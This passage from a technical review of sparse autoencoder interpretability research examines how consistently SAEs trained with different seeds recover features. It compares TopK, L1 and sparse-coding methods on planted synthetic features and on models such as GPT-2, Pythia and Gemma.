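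An average of 0.80 and a share of 30% could both hold, even for a single pair of SAEs, because Paulo and Belrose also require a latent's encoder direction to match that of its decoder partner. A latent with a good decoder match can fail that test. If both figures used the same cosines, they would not be quite compatible.

The SAEs also differ. In Song and colleagues' Pythia SAEs, about 83% of matched latents had a decoder cosine above 0.58 and the average was 0.82, so more than half must have been above 0.7. The Llama SAEs were eight times as wide, and overlap tends to fall with width.

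Averages can also hide large changes in individual features, so a steady average is weak evidence about any particular feature. Tajfar and Tajfar (2026), in *When can an interpretability claim be trusted?*, trained small dictionaries on planted features with three seeds. At their main cosine threshold, 55% of the features counted as recovered with some seeds but not with others, while the average score changed by at most 0.0054.

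Latents with similar directions do seem to have similar meanings. Song and colleagues had a language model explain each latent in a matched pair and rate how similar the two explanations were, from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.58 averaged 8.3, and those below 0.11 averaged 1.7. So high agreement usually means that two seeds learned a similar concept, but this test can't show whether that concept is one of the model's own features.

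### The conflict over TopK and L1

Song and colleagues conclude that TopK SAEs are the most consistent. Paulo and Belrose found the opposite on GPT-2, where L1 SAEs overlapped more than TopK SAEs at the same sparsity. The conflict isn't just between toy data and real models, because TopK also had the highest agreement in Song and colleagues' tests on language models:

| Design | Pythia-160M | Gemma 2 2B |
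|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| BatchTopK | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Matryoshka | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| JumpReLU | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Standard L1 | 0.47 | 0.57 |

One likely reason for the conflict is sparsity, which Song and colleagues did not hold equal across designs. On Pythia, the L1 SAE did best at the strongest penalty they tried, so a stronger one might have done better. Their L1 SAEs may also have been much denser than their TopK SAEs. With the same penalties and a narrower SAE on the same layer of Gemma, Ghosh and colleagues found about 1,290 and 910 active latents at the two weakest penalties. Song and colleagues' best TopK SAEs had 20 active latents on Pythia and 80 on Gemma.

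Even within one design, stability depends heavily on sparsity. Lim and colleagues found that the stability of their TopK latents collapsed at k = 256. A comparison between designs can therefore depend on the sparsity settings researchers choose.

Rarely active latents also lower the average for the L1 SAEs. On Pythia, the standard SAE had many latents that fired rarely or never, and their matches were close to random.

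The result also depends on the measure. By Paulo and Belrose's test, which requires the encoder to match too, Ghosh and colleagues' L1 SAE shared 47% of its latents with its reference SAE after 50 million tokens, compared with 29% for BatchTopK. This suggests that L1 can score higher than BatchTopK under that requirement, although the seed did not vary in this comparison.

TopK may have won the matched test because of how it handles negative values. The planted features have normally distributed strengths, so they are negative half the time. A standard L1 SAE uses a ReLU, which can't output negative values, so it needs two latents pointing in opposite directions to represent each feature, but it had only 16 latents for 16 features. In their theoretical analysis, Song and colleagues define a TopK encoder that keeps negative values and so needs only one latent per feature, although elsewhere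 they describe TopK as usually including a ReLU. If the toy experiment used the version that keeps negative values, the L1 SAE was at a disadvantage that has little to do with stability.

### Shared errors and hidden recovery

The uniqueness theorem implies that correct dictionaries agree, but it doesn't rule out agreement between incorrect ones. In feature hedging, for example, blending two features gives the lowest loss, so every well-trained seed should learn the same blend. The rule that agreement is about c² then fails, because the latents from two seeds deviate from the planted feature in the same direction and can match each other perfectly.

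This also makes it risky to choose k by agreement between seeds, as Song and colleagues recommend. They tested wrong values of k on data with 40 planted features in 8 dimensions, with 8 features active at a time. Recovery was best at the correct k of 8, and fell faster when k was too low than when it was too high. They suggest that a slightly high k is safer. The uniqueness theorem can't explain this peak, because 8 active features would need at least 16 dimensions to meet the spark condition.

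Song and colleagues found the highest agreement on Pythia-160M at k = 20, the lowest value they tried. A k that is too low encourages blending, and they acknowledge that high agreement with poor reconstruction can be a sign of this. On Gemma 2 2B, they found the highest agreement at k = 80, while *Sparse but Wrong* put the best L0 for one layer of the same model near 200. Choosing k by agreement alone could therefore favour SAEs that reproduce the same blends.

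Seeds can also disagree when the right features can be found, as they did with 160 latents for 80 planted features. In another case, Gerasimov and colleagues planted features that ordinary training failed to recover, and the corresponding latents were unstable. Because the data contained the information needed to find these features, the researchers could subtract the well-recovered features from the data, cluster what was left, and replace the unstable latents with the cluster centres.

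### Training SAEs to agree

If agreement often accompanies recovery, forcing SAEs to agree might improve them. Marks, Paren and colleagues tested this idea, which they call Mutual Feature Regularization, in *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). Their toy data resemble Conjecture's, with 512 planted features in 256 dimensions. The SAEs have 512 latents and use TopK with k = 36.

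That value of k may be wrong. Marks and colleagues say that 36 features are active per sample, but they also describe choosing one of 12 groups and activating three features in it. If the data follow that description, k is 12 times too high.

They first trained two ordinary SAEs and measured how similar each latent was to its match in the other SAE and to a planted feature. The correlation between the two similarities was 0.625, so agreement between the SAEs accounted for about 39% of the variation in similarity to planted features. A small group of rarely active latents, about 15 per SAE, matched closely across the two SAEs but resembled no planted feature.

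Some starting weights led to only about five such latents. Marks and colleagues could usually recognize the bad starts early, because some latents stayed inactive, often within the first 100 training steps. Restarting those runs raised the correlation to 0.668. They then trained SAEs in parallel with an extra penalty:

penalty = α × the average of (1 − MMCS) over all pairs of SAEs

The penalty is lowest when the SAEs' directions match. With both the restarts and the penalty, the SAEs recovered the planted features better, and the group of shared but wrong latents disappeared. Much of the improvement may come from the restarts, since adding the penalty changed the final reconstruction loss by only 2.4%.

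The results on GPT-2 are mixed. Marks and colleagues trained five SAEs together, with k from 6 to 30. Compared with ordinary training, the method cut the reconstruction error by 17.5% at k = 6 but raised it by 8.6% at k = 30. (They report the first figure as 21% because they divide by the new error instead of the old one.) When they replaced the layer's output with the SAE's reconstruction, GPT-2 predicted text better with the regularized SAE at every k. But these SAEs, trained on only two million tokens, were still poor substitutes for the layer. GPT-2's loss was between 9.4 and 10.1 with the regularized SAE, compared with 3.12 for the unmodified model.

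Agreement between regularized SAEs also doesn't show that their features are correct, because the penalty rewards similar directions whether or not they are correct. A researcher could train two groups of SAEs independently and measure agreement between the groups, but this would still not reveal a blend of features that both groups had learned because it lowers the loss.

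## Failed recovery at the correct width: tests with 3,072 to 12,288 features

TopK SAEs recovered the planted features almost perfectly in Song and colleagues' matched-width test, but that test had only 16 features. In 2026, two teams ran matched-width tests with thousands of features, and most of their SAEs failed. In one of these tests, a slower method of working out which features are active recovered nearly all the features, so the width did not prevent recovery there.

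### 3,200 features in 100 dimensions

Korznikov and colleagues matched both the width and the L0 of their SAEs to the data, with 3,200 latents for 3,200 features and 20 active at a time. They then counted how many planted features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with their nearest latent.

| Design | Equal frequencies | Long-tailed frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 3 features of 3,200 | 7–9% |
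| JumpReLU | almost none | 7–9% |
| Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% |

The three designs that failed still explained 67% to 73% of the variance in the activations. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit on the number of active features in each sample, which leaves training less room to find other ways of reconstructing the data.

In the long-tailed version, the SAEs recovered almost only the most common features, so the share of features recovered understates the share of firings they cover. Because the firing probabilities are spread evenly on a log scale, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all firings, and the most common 43% for about 99%. If TopK recovered features in order of frequency, it found nearly every feature that is active in a typical sample. Yet it explained 71% of the variance, the same as the other three designs. Its encoder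 probably activated the wrong features, or activated the right ones at the wrong strength.

The correct width is also less clear in this version. The rarest features fire about three times in a million samples, so they may hardly ever appear in an SAE's training data. A width of 3,200 matches the number of features in the generator, but fewer may be learnable from the training data.

### Reconstruction without recovery

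An SAE can explain two-thirds of the variance without finding any features because 3,200 directions cover a 100-dimensional space quite densely. Suppose the dictionary is completely random, and for each sample the encoder picks the 20 directions with the highest cosines to it. Each points slightly towards the sample, with a typical cosine of about 0.28. When the decoder adds them up, the parts that point towards the sample accumulate, while the sideways parts mostly cancel. If S is the sum of the 20 squared cosines, the share of variance explained is roughly

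S / (1 + S)

Here S is about 1.6, which gives 62%. This is a rough, unpublished estimate, but it suggests that 67% is little better than a random dictionary would achieve.

Korznikov and colleagues found something similar on a real model, Gemma 2 2B, using BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents. The fully trained SAE explained 85% of the variance. An SAE with decoder directions frozen at random values explained 43%, or 57% when they drew the random directions to match the spread of the real activations. An SAE whose decoder directions could move, but had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting points, explained 79%, and its automated interpretability scores were almost as high as with full training (0.88 against 0.90).

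The 79% is weaker evidence than it seems, because these "soft-frozen" dictionaries could still learn a lot. A direction can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its random start and still have a cosine of 0.6 with a real feature (0.8² + 0.6² = 1), whereas chance would give about 0.1 in this space. The fully frozen dictionaries are the cleaner comparison.

Frozen versions of TopK also did well on Gemma, and Korznikov and colleagues conclude that TopK's success on planted features is an artifact of the simplified data. That may be true, but the scores they used on Gemma can't measure recovery, so those scores can't show whether TopK found more of the model's features than the other designs did.

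### Four planted counts in 768 dimensions

Choi and colleagues varied the number of planted features from 3,072 to 12,288, with about 60 active per sample. They trained each SAE with three seeds on a million samples for five epochs. They don't state the SAEs' widths directly, but their counts of unusable latents imply that the widths matched the number of features. In one run on 12,288 features, for example, 10,167 latents were dead, none were duplicates, and 17% were usable, which implies a total of about 12,250 latents.

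When all features fired equally often, the one-to-one matching scores for decoder directions were:

| Planted features and latents | ReLU with L1 penalty | TopK | Matching pursuit | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.983 | 0.982 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| 6,144 | 0.970 | 0.810 | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| 9,216 | 0.777 | 0.227 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| 12,288 | 0.367 | 0.181 | 0.18 | 0.16 |

The last column uses the formula for random directions, which gives slightly high values. At 12,288 features, the TopK SAE had therefore learned almost nothing about the planted directions. It explained 40% of the variance, the same as the estimate above for a random dictionary of this size.

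These results don't support the idea that TopK's strict limit is what matters. In Choi and colleagues' tests with equal frequencies, TopK and BatchTopK never differed by more than 0.05, and at 12,288 features the plain ReLU design did better than both. The large gap between TopK and BatchTopK in the 100-dimensional test may depend on training details.

Choi and colleagues also made some features fire more often than others, setting the firing probability of the feature with rank r proportional to r^(−β). At β = 1 with 12,288 features, the six most common features fire in every sample and the rarest fires in about 0.05% of samples.

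| β | ReLU, 3,072 features | TopK, 3,072 features | ReLU, 12,288 features | TopK, 12,288 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| 1.0 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.36 |

Skew hurts recovery when there are 3,072 features, but it doubles TopK's score when there are 12,288. This is probably because skew makes some features very common, and the SAE can learn those even when it cannot learn the rest. Recovering about a quarter of the features perfectly and the others only at chance level would give an average of 0.36.

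### Are the tests solvable?

A test is unfair if no method could pass it. Both tests have more than twice as many dimensions as active features, so they easily meet the spark condition, which guarantees that the sparse code is unique. Finding that code could still take an impractical search.

Compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, offers a more practical guide. If the dictionary is known and its directions are random, an L1 method can usually find which k of N features are active when the number of dimensions exceeds roughly

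2k ln(N/k)

Neither team reports this check, so the figures below are a separate calculation.

| Test | Active features (k) | Dimensions needed | Dimensions available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korznikov and colleagues, 3,200 features | 20 | about 203 | 100 |
| Choi and colleagues, 3,072 features | 60 | about 472 | 768 |
| Choi and colleagues, 12,288 features | 60 | about 639 | 768 |

By this rule, all of Choi and colleagues' tests are solvable and the 100-dimensional test is too crowded. Korznikov and colleagues used 32 features per dimension because they wanted a more realistic ratio than the roughly two per dimension common in earlier toy experiments. But they kept 20 features active in only 100 dimensions, so the active features interfere with each other far more than they would in a larger space with the same ratio.

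The rule is approximate. O'Neill and colleagues state it without the factor of 2, which makes the 100-dimensional test borderline because it would need just over 100 dimensions. The rule also applies to a known dictionary and a single sample. Learning a dictionary is harder because the directions are unknown, but it can average over many samples and so can succeed despite some errors in individual codes. TopK's 99.9% recovery in the crowded test shows that the planted directions can be learned there. The same design failed on 12,288 features in 768 dimensions, where the rule predicts an easier problem, so the rule does not predict which SAEs will succeed.

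### What a one-pass encoder gets wrong

An SAE's encoder computes all its latents in one step. In this approach, called amortized inference, the encoder learns one general procedure during training and applies it to every new sample with little computation. Sparse coding instead solves a new optimization problem for each sample. The amortization gap is the accuracy lost by using the learned procedure instead of optimizing for each sample, and O'Neill and colleagues proved that SAE encoders have this gap.

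Suppose an SAE has learned every planted direction perfectly and its encoder measures each feature by projecting the activation onto that feature's direction. With 60 active features in 768 dimensions, interference from the other features typically raises or lowers each measurement by about 0.3, compared with an average feature strength of about 1.

That is small for any one feature, but over 12,000 inactive features also get random readings, some of them large. If the encoder keeps the 60 highest readings, only about 40 will belong to active features. In Korznikov and colleagues' 100-dimensional data, the interference is about 0.46, and only about 7 of the top 20 readings would belong to active features. A trained encoder may not use these exact projections, but with random directions and equal frequencies it can't do much better in a single linear step.

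Choi and colleagues measured the gap by freezing each trained dictionary and replacing the encoder with sparse coding. With 3,072 features, this raised the ReLU SAE's coefficient score from 0.83 to 0.975 and its share of variance explained from 66% to 89%. With 12,288 features, it raised the ReLU SAE's coefficient score only from 0.157 to 0.168 and left TopK's at 0.023, because the dictionaries didn't contain the true features.

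Bad codes during training can also produce a bad dictionary, because decoder updates depend on which latents were active. If a latent fires mostly on samples that don't contain its feature, training pulls its direction towards unrelated features. In small tests with 16 features in 8 dimensions, O'Neill and colleagues found that sparse coding during training improved scores for both directions and coefficients by about 10% or more compared with an SAE.

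### Sparse coding for each sample

Choi and colleagues based Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning (ConSDL) on this idea. ConSDL has a decoder but no encoder. Each training step has three parts.

1. **Find the active latents.** For each sample, ConSDL looks for the non-negative coefficients zⱼ that minimize ½‖x − Σⱼ zⱼwⱼ − c‖² + λ Σⱼ zⱼ. It starts from zero and improves them over 30 to 50 rounds. Each round compares the current reconstruction with the sample and adjusts the coefficients to reduce the remaining error. Once the right latents account for part of the sample, that part no longer raises the coefficients of latents that merely overlap with them.
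2. **Correct the strengths.** To undo the shrinkage that the L1 penalty causes, ConSDL keeps the same active latents but re-estimates their strengths without the penalty.
3. **Update the dictionary.** With the coefficients held fixed, it adjusts the decoder to reduce the reconstruction error. A further penalty pushes apart latents that are active on the same sample and point in similar directions.

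In all 16 combinations of planted count and skew, ConSDL's direction score was between 0.92 and 1.00 and its coefficient score was between 0.90 and 1.00. With 12,288 equally frequent features, ConSDL scored 0.98 and TopK scored 0.181. Both used the same million samples and the same width, so recovery was possible with that much data at that width.

The encoder may not be the only cause of the failures, because ConSDL differs from an SAE in several ways. Like ConSDL, the matching pursuit SAE works out each sample's code step by step, yet its score fell from 0.99 with 6,144 features to 0.17 with 9,216. Barin-Pacela and colleagues used sparse coding throughout training and also reported much worse recovery with larger dictionaries. Ordinary SAEs might also do better with longer training, since five passes over a million samples is only about 39,000 updates, and dictionaries can keep improving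 long after reconstruction has levelled off.

Choi and colleagues tuned ConSDL's penalty and number of correction steps separately for each dataset. For TopK, they tried three values of k and reported the best. Near-perfect recovery is possible on these data, but a researcher who doesn't know the planted count, the skew or the true L0 would have less guidance in choosing these settings. At β = 1, ConSDL used 103 to 128 latents per sample, about twice the number of active features.

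### Cost and results on real models

ConSDL is much slower than an SAE. For 12,288 latents on Pythia-160M, training took 10.5 microseconds per token on one H100 GPU, compared with 1.05 for TopK. Computing the latents after training took 8.2 microseconds per token, compared with 0.37. Sparse coding accounts for about 69% of the training time.

Choi and colleagues tested it on two language models, Pythia-160M and GPT-2 Small, and two image models, CLIP and DINOv2. They trained dictionaries of three widths at three sparsity levels, with three seeds each. The table shows average agreement between seeds:

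| Method | Directions | Coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| ConSDL | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| TopK | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Matryoshka | 0.53 | 0.51 |

The gains are largest on the image models. On Pythia, the ReLU SAE matched ConSDL on directions (0.85) and nearly matched it on coefficients (0.76 against 0.77). But the ReLU SAE had more duplicate latents, which can inflate agreement. When Choi and colleagues trained ConSDL on CLIP without the penalty on similar latents, agreement was 0.85 but fell to 0.78 after they removed the duplicates.

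The comparison also favours ConSDL and the ReLU SAE over TopK. Choi and colleagues chose the penalties for the first two methods from settings near the target L0, using a score that includes agreement between seeds. They could not tune TopK this way because the target L0 fixed its k.

Removing the encoder was not enough on Pythia. Sparse coding without the correction of strengths or the penalty on similar latents left 9,767 of 12,288 latents dead and had an agreement of 0.29. Adding the correction raised agreement to 0.84 and eliminated the dead latents. On GPT-2, O'Neill and colleagues found that latents from sparse coding were about as interpretable as those from an SAE, with median scores around 0.6, while an encoder with one hidden layer reached 0.83. They suspect that their sparse coding was poorly optimized.

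These tests add evidence to the dispute over whether TopK or L1 SAEs agree more across seeds, and they show that neither design is more stable in general. At 12,288 latents and an L0 near 128, the ReLU SAEs agreed more than TopK on both Pythia (0.80 against 0.61) and GPT-2 (0.84 against 0.69), which fits Paulo and Belrose's finding. But on GPT-2 at an L0 near 32, TopK agreed more (0.80 against 0.42), because more than 7,000 of the ReLU SAE's latents had died.

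### Agreement between seeds as a guide to recovery

Choi and colleagues measured the correlation between seed agreement and recovery for seven methods on all 16 synthetic datasets. It was 0.90 for directions and 0.99 for coefficients. This is much stronger evidence than Song and colleagues' small matched test, because the scores here cover the whole range from chance to near-perfect recovery.

Four cases show what agreement can reveal:

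| Method and data | Recovery of directions | Agreement on directions | Agreement on coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, 6,144 features, β = 0 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| ReLU, 12,288 features, β = 0 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| TopK, 12,288 features, β = 1 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| Matching pursuit, 12,288 features, β = 1 | 0.19 | 0.60 | 0.05 |

In the TopK run with 6,144 features, agreement is close to the square of recovery (0.81² = 0.66), as expected when the errors in different seeds are unrelated. The two middle rows have nearly the same recovery but different agreement. For TopK, two seeds agree about as well as each matches the planted features, as expected if the SAE finds a quarter of the features perfectly and the rest at chance level. For the ReLU SAE, agreement is lower than recovery, as expected if most latents are only roughly right.

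The matching pursuit SAE is a clear exception, because its seeds agreed at 0.60 although its recovery was barely above chance. The pattern was similar for all four numbers of planted features at β = 1. Perhaps many of its latents point partly towards the average activation, which is the same for every seed. That would raise the cosine between any two latents without bringing either closer to a planted feature. Agreement on coefficients was only 0.05, so checking both measures would have revealed the failure.

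The correlation supports treating disagreement between seeds as a warning sign. On data like these, seeds that disagree have usually failed to recover many of the features, and seeds that agree on both directions and coefficients have usually succeeded. Choi and colleagues also caution that agreement alone doesn't establish recovery.

A researcher can't use the synthetic results to convert ConSDL's agreement of 0.84 on real models into a recovery score. In the synthetic data, features fire independently with skewed frequencies, and every SAE has the correct width. In real models, features are probably correlated and the SAE's width may be wrong. Under those conditions, feature hedging could produce high agreement with poor recovery.

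### Reading a low point on a recovery curve

With equal frequencies, TopK's recovery falls from 0.98 to 0.18 as its width and the number of planted features increase together from 3,072 to 12,288. Agreement between its seeds falls from 0.97 to 0.15. Every SAE in this comparison has the correct width, but someone who saw only the widths and the scores might conclude that the data contain about 3,072 features and that the larger SAEs are too wide.

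A low score can also occur because the encoder is too simple or training stopped too early. Adding features also leaves fewer examples of each one. In a million samples, each feature fires about 19,500 times if there are 3,072 equally common features, but only about 4,900 times if there are 12,288. L0 affects the score too. When Korznikov and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on SynthSAEBench, raising k from 20 to 100 increased MMCS from 0.64 to 0.83.

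Sulam and colleagues' results with oversized dictionaries suggest that the best width for training may be larger than the number of planted features. Recovery could then be low at the correct width and higher at a larger one.

To attribute the failed recovery to width, a researcher would have to vary the width on the same data, retune the sparsity each time, and check that the result holds with a different inference method. Neither team varied the width for a fixed set of planted features. Running ConSDL at several widths on the 12,288-feature data would show whether recovery and agreement peak at the planted count once inference is no longer the main problem.

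## Planted features that share a small subspace

In most planted tests, the features point in random directions across the whole space, so they are well separated. If some features are crowded into a small subspace, training runs with different seeds can recover them differently even when the width and sparsity are right. Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of such crowding in GPT-2 and reproduced the differences between seeds with planted features. Their planted model can also be used to test whether the overlap between seeds can reveal the number of features.

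### How often a latent reappears

Gerasimov and colleagues estimated, for each latent, the probability that it reappears in another training run, whereas most studies of seeds report one overlap figure for a whole dictionary. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2, using a billion tokens. Each SAE had 16,384 latents, with 64 active per token. The SAEs all saw the same data in the same order and differed only in their starting weights.

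One SAE serves as the anchor. For each of its latents i, with direction wᵢ, the estimated reappearance probability is

p̂ᵢ = (number of other SAEs with a latent whose cosine with wᵢ is at least 0.7) / 95

Two anchor latents may match the same partner, but one-to-one matching gives almost the same set of matched latents. Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if p̂ᵢ is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05.

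The average is about 0.75, so a typical pair of these SAEs has a seed overlap of about 75%. If every latent had the same 75% chance of reappearing, about 95% of the estimates would fall between 0.66 and 0.84. Instead, the distribution has a peak near each end. About 52% of the latents are stable, 10% are unstable, and relatively few are near the middle. (A separate table gives 45% and 8% for the same layer and width, so the exact shares depend on details of the runs.)

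The 75% is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's 42% on Pythia-160M, partly because their test also requires the encoder directions to match. Their SAEs were also twice as wide.

The shares vary with the design of the SAE:

| Design | Active latents | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81% |
| Standard L1 | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 62% |
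| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62% |

The L1 SAE with 91 active latents explains almost as much variance as the TopK SAE with 32, and its share of unstable latents is about a ninth as large. Gerasimov and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between stability and reconstruction, but in this comparison the trade-off is mostly between stability and sparsity. These results agree with Paulo and Belrose's finding that L1 SAEs on GPT-2 overlap more across seeds than TopK SAEs do.

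Width has no consistent effect. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the width from 16,384 to 65,536 latents, the unstable share fell from 22% to 9% at layer 4 of GPT-2 but rose from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia-160M.

### What the unstable latents respond to

In the main GPT-2 setting, unstable latents fire on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Unstable latents still fire about 1.8 million times in a billion tokens, so a shortage of examples is unlikely to explain most of the instability.

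Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much stable and unstable latents matter by setting some of each to zero and measuring the damage to the SAE's reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. They removed four unstable latents for every stable one, which more than made up for the difference in firing rates, but removing the unstable latents still did much less damage.

Stable and unstable latents also respond to different things. A language model wrote an explanation for each latent. Among the more accurate explanations, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of those for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% of those for unstable latents and 32% of those for stable ones. For example, one unstable latent responds to words starting with "wr", and one stable latent responds to "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. Given only the explanations, GPT-5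 could distinguish the two groups with 88% accuracy on 100 test cases.

More training removed only part of the instability. At 10 billion tokens, about 8% of the latents (roughly 1,300) were still unstable, and the stable share was rising more and more slowly.

They also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Few latents were stable there over a wide range of cosine thresholds, so the stable latents in the trained model depend on something that GPT-2 learned. Automatic explanations could still score well on the random model, so interpretability scores alone would not have revealed the difference. However, stable latents can be blends of features.

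### A shared region of activation space

The unstable latents of different seeds don't match one by one, but they do lie in similar parts of the space. Gerasimov and colleagues measured how many dimensions each group fills with the effective rank, which is

exp(−Σₖ qₖ ln qₖ)

Here qₖ is the kth singular value of the matrix of directions, divided by the sum of all the singular values. If the directions spread evenly over r dimensions, the effective rank is r. For groups of equal size, the effective rank was about 500 for unstable latents and 620 for stable ones, out of 768 dimensions.

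They then found that the main dimensions of one seed's unstable latents accounted for another seed's unstable latents almost as well as for the first seed's. A simple classifier trained to recognize unstable directions in one seed worked nearly as well on other seeds, with an F1 of about 0.7, compared with about 0.2 for labelling every latent unstable.

The classifier is stronger evidence than the agreement between subspaces. The shared subspace is so large that a random 500-dimensional subspace would capture about 65% of the squared length of any direction. Some of the agreement could also come from the activations themselves, which vary more in some dimensions than in others.

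Lim and colleagues found that matched latents fire on the same tokens. They cite this as evidence against one version of the shared-subspace account, in which a latent matches an arbitrary neighbour in the subspace. Their finding concerns latents that have a match, while Gerasimov and colleagues use shared subspaces to explain latents that don't, so both can be right.

### Eighty separate features and twenty in a plane

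Gerasimov and colleagues built a planted model to test whether a shared subspace is enough to make latents unstable:

1. They drew 80 features as generic directions in 32 dimensions.
2. They chose a plane in the same space and placed 20 more features in it. In matrix form, these are the rows of UV, where V is a 2 × 32 matrix that fixes the plane and U is a 20 × 2 matrix that sets each feature's position in it.
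3. They made each sample by picking 8 of the 100 features and adding them up, each with a strength of 1.
4. They trained TopK SAEs from several seeds and matched the latents with each other and with the planted features.

The latents for the 80 generic features reappeared in almost every seed and matched the planted directions almost perfectly. The latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time and matched poorly. Other choices of subspace dimension and sparsity gave the same pattern.

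The features in the plane are hard to identify because many sets of directions describe a plane equally well. Any two directions in the plane that aren't parallel can be combined to give every point in it. Latents can't be negative, so an SAE needs at least three directions to reach every part of the plane, but infinitely many sets of three would work. Hillar and Sommer's uniqueness theorem doesn't apply because, with eight active features, it requires every set of 16 planted directions to be linearly independent, and any three directions in a plane are dependent.

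The samples do contain enough information to identify the 20 features, because every feature has a strength of 1. In about 34% of samples, exactly one feature from the plane is active, and subtracting the generic features leaves that feature exactly. But learning the correct directions would reduce an SAE's loss only slightly. Suppose its 20 latents are evenly spaced around the plane at the wrong angles, and its encoder makes no mistakes. In the 50% of samples where two or more features from the plane are active, the two latents nearest their sum can rebuild it exactly. Where only one is active, the nearest latent is at most 9 degrees away, and the squared error averages about 0.8% of the feature's squared length.

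Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that the SAEs recover the subspace but not the individual features in it. The learned latents for the 20 features had a lower effective rank than the others, and their subspaces were clearly more similar across seeds than random ones. But the recovery can't be complete. If both seeds had 20 latents spread around the plane, neighbouring latents would be about 18 degrees apart, and nearly every latent would have a match, since the cosine threshold of 0.7 allows an angle of about 46 degrees. The reappearance rate of 25% suggests that many of these latents point partly out of the plane. They may have died or picked up pieces of other features.

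The clustering repair mentioned earlier starts from samples in which exactly one unstable latent is active. The researchers added that latent's contribution back to the reconstruction error:

x − x̂ + (contribution of the unstable latent) ≈ the planted feature

The centres of 20 clusters of these vectors were much closer to the planted features than the unstable latents they replaced. However, freezing the new directions and retraining the encoder did not improve the variance explained. This fits the calculation above, in which the right directions barely reduce the loss. The repair also requires knowing that there are 20 features, so it isn't a method for real models, where that number is unknown.

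The planted model shows that a shared subspace can cause seed dependence. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove that every unstable latent in a real model arises this way. The planted subspace also takes up a much smaller share of the available dimensions, 2 of 32, than the unstable latents in GPT-2, which fill about 500 of 768.

### Concepts with several valid bases

The 20 planted features have correct directions, even if the SAEs miss them, but some concepts in real models may have no single correct set of directions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) examines concepts that Llama 3.1 8B represents as curved shapes. The days of the week lie around a circle, years follow a helix, and colours form a curved surface. Several sets of latents can describe such a shape equally well, so the paper argues that different seeds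 may produce "different but equally valid decompositions".

An SAE can represent a circle with a few latents that together span its plane, instead of dividing the circle into arcs. Bhalla and colleagues prove that an ideal sparse-coding method will represent a concept with a given set of k latents if those latents span the concept's subspace, every pair of latents in the dictionary has an absolute cosine below 1/(2k − 1), and the reconstruction error is small. For a plane, the limit is 1/3, so the dictionary can have only two latents in that plane, at least 70 degrees apart. Another SAE could still meet the same conditions with a different pair in the same plane.

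The SAEs trained on Llama spread each concept over more latents than its subspace has dimensions, and the latents' ranges overlapped. For the concept of years, most SAEs had some latents that fire on years ending in a particular digit and others that fire on years in a particular decade.

Bhalla and colleagues found that decoder directions aligned only weakly across SAEs of different designs, but the latents' activity on examples of a single concept, such as the days of the week, aligned strongly. This suggests that the SAEs preserve the same shape with different latents. Because the comparison did not include different seeds of one design, it supports the group's explanation of seed dependence only indirectly.

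It also suggests that decoder cosines are a poor way to find shared structure. In the paper's tests, the latents for one concept often had dissimilar directions, and cosines failed to group them. Measures of which latents fire together worked better.

### Pooling latents from many seeds

Even if a concept has several valid sets of latents, a researcher may prefer the latents that most seeds find. Gerasimov and colleagues built dictionaries from such latents. They went through the latents of several SAEs in order and added each one to a pool only if its cosine with every latent already there was below 0.7. They then estimated each pooled latent's reappearance probability, initialized a new SAE with the 16,384 most likely to reappear, and trained it briefly on about two million tokens.

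The new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable latents, even with a modest number of source SAEs. A dictionary built from the least probable latents did worse than an SAE trained from random weights on the same two million tokens. Results on standard tests of SAE quality were mixed but close. For example, the average interpretability score rose from 0.82 to 0.85, while two measures of how precisely latents control a concept fell slightly.

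*Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* also combines SAEs trained from different starting weights. Its second method trains SAEs in sequence, each on the error left by the earlier ones. Gerasimov and colleagues' version removes near-duplicates and keeps the dictionary at its original width.

The brief training made some of the pooled latents less stable. In one run, every latent started with a reappearance probability of about 0.3 or more, but some ended lower. Gerasimov and colleagues take this as evidence that less stable directions can help reconstruction and are not simply random. Their method avoids a trade-off between stability and reconstruction but requires training several SAEs first.

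### Counting features by seed overlap

The method that ecologists use for animal populations turns seed overlap into an estimate of the number of features. For two SAEs of width L whose seed overlap is s, it gives

estimated number of features = L / s

For Paulo and Belrose's Llama SAEs, this is about 437,000 features. No published study seems to have counted features this way, so this figure and the estimates below are calculated here from published overlap rates.

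The planted model, which has 100 features, provides a check on the formula. Gerasimov and colleagues don't state the SAEs' width, but their repair of the dictionary implies 100 latents, one for each planted feature. If 80 latents always reappear and 20 reappear a quarter of the time, the overlap is (80 + 5)/100 = 85%, and the formula gives 118 features instead of 100.

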